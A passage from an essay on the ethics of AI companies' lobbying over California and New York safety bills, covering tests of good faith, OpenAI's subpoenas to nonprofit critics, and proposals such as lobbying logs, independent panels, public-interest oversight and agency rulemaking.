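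*What's the Point of Efficiency?* (2024) objects that Heath's approach would permit significant harms even if markets worked perfectly. People may deserve protection from a deadly risk even when the protection costs more than economists would say it is worth, but Heath's principle gives companies no clear reason to accept such a rule.

### Three cases

Suppose a bill would make a developer spend $20 million on safety tests. In the first case, the developer sincerely believes the tests would detect nothing. Under both views, it may oppose the bill. Read literally, Heath's duty would protect any well-meant rule, however badly designed, but a useless test corrects no market failure and wastes the money. A company can easily talk itself into a belief that saves it $20 million, so it should at least ask its own safety researchers whether they agree, and show lawmakers the evidence.

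In the second case, the developer's internal analysis finds that the tests would prevent $200 million in expected harm to other people. Under Heath's view, the developer may not oppose the bill, because its savings would come at those people's expense. Under Friedman's view, it may not tell lawmakers that the tests don't work, because that would be deception, which he ruled out. But he seems to allow it to complain truthfully about the $20 million and say nothing about the $200 million.

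That is a bad result because lawmakers may have no other way to learn about the benefit. It also fits poorly with Friedman's own reasoning, since he criticized people who use business to achieve undemocratically what they could not persuade a majority to support. A company that hides the main evidence for a bill also keeps voters and legislators from making an informed choice.

In the third case, the developer endorses the bill while its trade group campaigns against it. Friedman discussed a similar practice, in which companies present self-interested spending as social responsibility. He could not "summon much indignation" about this, but he admired owners who refused to do it because they thought it came close to fraud. Heath's view is harsher than Friedman's if the bill is useful, because the company is helping to pay for the opposition.

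A trade group may oppose a rule that one of its members supports, simply because that member was outvoted. An outvoted company can say publicly that it disagrees. If it doesn't, outsiders have to guess. The Future of Life Institute counts three groups' campaigns against New York's RAISE Act as opposition by Meta, partly because Meta co-founded one of the groups, Tech:NYC. That is a reasonable inference, but a member doesn't necessarily share every position its trade group takes.

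### Four tests of good faith

Outsiders rarely know what a company privately believes, but one sign is whether it offers workable replacement text with its objection. The trade coalition did this when it suggested wording on contractors in SB 53, whereas OpenAI's 2024 letter against SB 1047 proposed no changes. A company may honestly think that no version of a rule would work, but it should then explain how else to reduce the danger.

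The replacement also has to preserve the protection. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, said that OpenAI had asked Governor Newsom to waive all of SB 53's requirements for any company that did evaluation work with the federal government. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces this account and OpenAI's reply that it had only offered comments to harmonize the bill with other standards. Excusing a company from state duties that duplicate federal ones would be harmonization. But if Calvin's account is right, the proposal would also have removed duties that had no federal equivalent.

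The second test is whether a company's public and private positions match. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it wrote that regulators should be able to update rules as technology changes. A year later, its leaked draft bill gave the Commerce Department almost no power to write rules. Anthropic may have changed its mind because it came to fear the Trump administration, but lawmakers should not have to infer that from a leak.

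A third sign is whether the company supports a bill once lawmakers have met its stated objection. Anthropic criticized the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047 and later endorsed SB 53, which relied on disclosure instead. The trade coalition won many of the changes it wanted to SB 53 but still opposed the bill. It had other objections, which may have been sincere. Lawmakers can make this test fairer by asking each company at the start for all its objections and the changes that would win its support. Support alone proves little, because a company will also support a bill it has made harmless.

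Finally, a company should disclose whom it funds. Federal lobbying reports generally don't show gifts to think tanks and advocacy groups, so lawmakers may hear from several groups that seem independent but share a funder. Leaders' personal gifts matter too, as the Brockman donation showed. The same standard should apply to nonprofits that lobby for stricter rules, with some protection for small donors. In 2021 the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities report their major donors to the state, partly because it could deter people from giving. Requiring companies to report their own large gifts would carry less of that risk.

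### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

OpenAI has itself demanded to know who funds its critics. Krietzberg's *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (2025) reports that in early August 2025, while California legislators were debating SB 53, the company served one subpoena on Encode, a sponsor of the bill, and another on Calvin personally. A sheriff's deputy delivered Calvin's subpoena to his home at dinnertime. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reports that at least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas.

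The subpoenas were part of a lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from converting to a for-profit structure. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know whether a competitor was behind Encode, whose funding was not fully public. He called subpoenas a routine way to gather facts from an organization that had joined a legal dispute. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* reports that he also called service by a sheriff standard procedure.

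Kwon published the nine requests made to Calvin, and some were reasonable. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court, so it had a legitimate interest in any money he had given to Encode. But the seventh request was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", with Musk's involvement mentioned only as one example. Kwon replied that lawyers routinely ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower set.

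That may be ordinary practice between large companies, but it is much harder on a nonprofit with three employees. Free legal help saved Encode thousands of dollars or more, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, said in Landymore's *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands* that insurance brokers refused to cover his group after news coverage of its subpoena.

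The evidence doesn't establish Calvin's belief that OpenAI used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Johnston's subpoena did not mention SB 53, and another recipient, the San Francisco Foundation, had criticized OpenAI over its charitable assets. The company may therefore have been more worried about its restructuring than about the bill. But Johnston said that his group had no part in the lawsuit and had taken no money from Musk, which makes the demand for its communications harder to justify.

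OpenAI would have lost very little in the lawsuit by asking Encode only about Musk and other competitors. With the broader request, OpenAI could have learned how its opponents had lobbied for a bill that would regulate it, and which legislators they had spoken to. Calvin refused to hand over these communications, and he said OpenAI never replied to his objection. OpenAI later won at trial against Musk, as Bloomberg Law noted in *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but that victory doesn't justify the seventh request. Whatever the company intended, the request went too far, because other small groups could reasonably conclude that supporting a bill might bring them a legal demand they can't afford to fight.

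### Better information for lawmakers

Heath treats rent-seeking (pursuing profit through political favors) as one way companies cause markets to fail. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that when rent-seeking harms society, the failure is the government's. If that is right, lawmakers can't rely on companies' consciences and should change their own procedures.

Lawmakers can get advice from an independent panel before drafting a bill. California did this after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and appointed a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group published a draft for comment before issuing its final report. According to CSIS, in the report the group treated transparency as a way to advance safety research and proposed that independent experts test models' performance and vulnerabilities.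 Anthropic summarized the group's approach as "trust but verify".

A report like this gives the public something to compare a bill with. Because the group had favored outside assessment, anyone could see that legislators were departing from its advice when they removed the audits from SB 53. A panel can also give both parties some common evidence. Tran and colleagues point to research which found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cited largely different science, with only 5% of the papers cited by both sides.

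But California's panel had finished its work before the hardest bargaining began, and it had no power to defend its recommendations. Legislators could partly fix this by asking a panel to comment publicly on the final text before they vote. A panel's independence also depends on who chooses it. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and had co-founded an AI start-up in which Andreessen Horowitz invested. The report still favored outside assessment, so these ties may have done little harm, but a governor who wanted a more lenient report could appoint experts inclined to write one.

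Public logs would help with the bargaining stage. A log would list everyone who met a legislator or senior official about a bill, along with any wording they proposed. The European Commission has disclosed its commissioners' meetings with lobbyists since 2014. US federal lobbying reports list the issues and the chamber or agency that a lobbyist contacted, but not the individual official or the wording requested. In California, a log might have shown who asked legislators to remove financial damage from SB 53's definition of a reportable loss of control.

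Logs would miss conversations that nobody records, such as many of a president's phone calls. They could also expose an employee who warns a legislator about a dangerous model, so they would need an exception for whistleblowers. But they would apply to both sides, whereas OpenAI's subpoena would have given one company a private view of its opponents' lobbying.

Federal agencies already do part of this by publishing most of the comments they receive on proposed rules, but Tran and colleagues had to file a freedom of information request to get 146 comments on one docket. They cite a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Another study they cite found that opponents of federal tobacco rules relied more than supporters did on sources with conflicts of interest and on research that wasn't peer reviewed.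 Agencies could therefore ask commenters to say who paid for the studies they cite, which would cost very little and help officials judge how far to trust the data.

The government needs its own technical staff to check developers' technical claims, because disclosure doesn't show whether those claims are true. CAISI, the federal testing center, has agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI before release. If a developer says that a model can't help with a cyberattack, CAISI can test that claim. But the agreements are voluntary, and a state legislator can't demand the results. Frontier developers can also pay far more than the government, so CAISI may struggle to keep its best people.

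Politicians can also close or redirect an expert office. Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technical questions, then stopped funding it in 1995. The Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI. Funding an office for several years at a time would make it harder for politicians to punish the office for an unwelcome finding, though a later Congress could still cut the money.

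### Moving between government and industry

Officials who hope to work for an AI company may hesitate to offend it, and former officials can sell their contacts. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), the economists Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24% of their revenue when that senator left office, which is good evidence that the contacts are valuable. Federal law bars former senators from lobbying Congress for two years and former House members for one.

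It is less clear that the prospect of an industry job makes officials lenient. DeHaan and colleagues (2015) studied lawyers who brought civil cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission, a US financial regulator. Their results suggested that, on average, the prospect of a private job encouraged tougher enforcement, perhaps because lawyers wanted to show future employers their skill. An AI evaluator might likewise build a reputation by finding dangers that others missed.

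A long ban on industry jobs could therefore do more harm than good, because few engineers would join CAISI if they then had to leave their field for five years. A better rule would let them return to industry but stop them from contacting their old office on an employer's behalf. It would also stop officials from working on a company's case while negotiating for a job there. This rule would not stop a former official from calling the president on his own behalf, as David Sacks reportedly did in May 2026.

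### A seat for public-interest groups

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a stronger protection, which they called tripartism. A public-interest group would see all the information the regulator sees and join its negotiations with companies. The group would also have the same power as the regulator to enforce the law in court. If a company won over the regulator, the group could still object and sue.

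For frontier AI, this would address the main weakness of groups like Encode as opposing advisers, which is that they can't see the developers' evidence. California already receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models. A chosen group could read these summaries under the same duty of confidentiality and challenge the state if it ignored a serious warning.

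A company could also try to win over the group. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting groups compete for the role, so that a tougher one could replace one that had grown too friendly. In AI, a leak could also give an attacker useful details, and a group funded by one developer might be harsher on that developer's rivals. An uncompromising group might sue over minor faults until companies stopped sharing anything voluntarily. Lawmakers could reduce these risks by requiring the group to disclose its funders and limiting access to the most dangerous technical details.

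The role would also cost money. California's utility regulator offers a possible model, since it can order utilities to pay the costs of groups that contribute substantially to its decisions. Without something similar, only groups with rich donors could afford to participate.

### Rules an agency can change

SB 53's compute threshold shows how quickly a law can become outdated when only the legislature can change it. An agency with the power to update the threshold could correct it within months. Companies would also gain less from winning a loophole, because the agency could close it.

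Discretion has its own risks. An agency can weaken a rule as easily as strengthen it, and its decisions usually attract less attention than a vote in the legislature. A president can also use discretion against particular companies. CSIS reports that in spring 2026 the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the administration might require AI models with major security implications to be "proven safe" before release. Trump's June order made cooperation voluntary, but ten days later the government used export controls against two of Anthropic's models. The government may have had a good security reason, but a developer could hardly have predicted this from the order.

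Anthropic's draft bill would have limited this risk only by leaving most corrections to Congress. A better approach is to treat general rules differently from orders against a single company. An agency should have fairly broad power to update rules that apply to every comparable developer, because a president can't easily use such a rule to punish one company and spare another. The agency should have to publish its reasons and take comments before changing a rule, and it should not be able to go below a minimum set by the legislature.

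Orders against one company are the easiest to abuse, so an emergency suspension should lapse within days unless a court extends it. If the agency protected a favored developer by doing nothing, a public-interest group with the power to sue could ask a court to order the agency to act.
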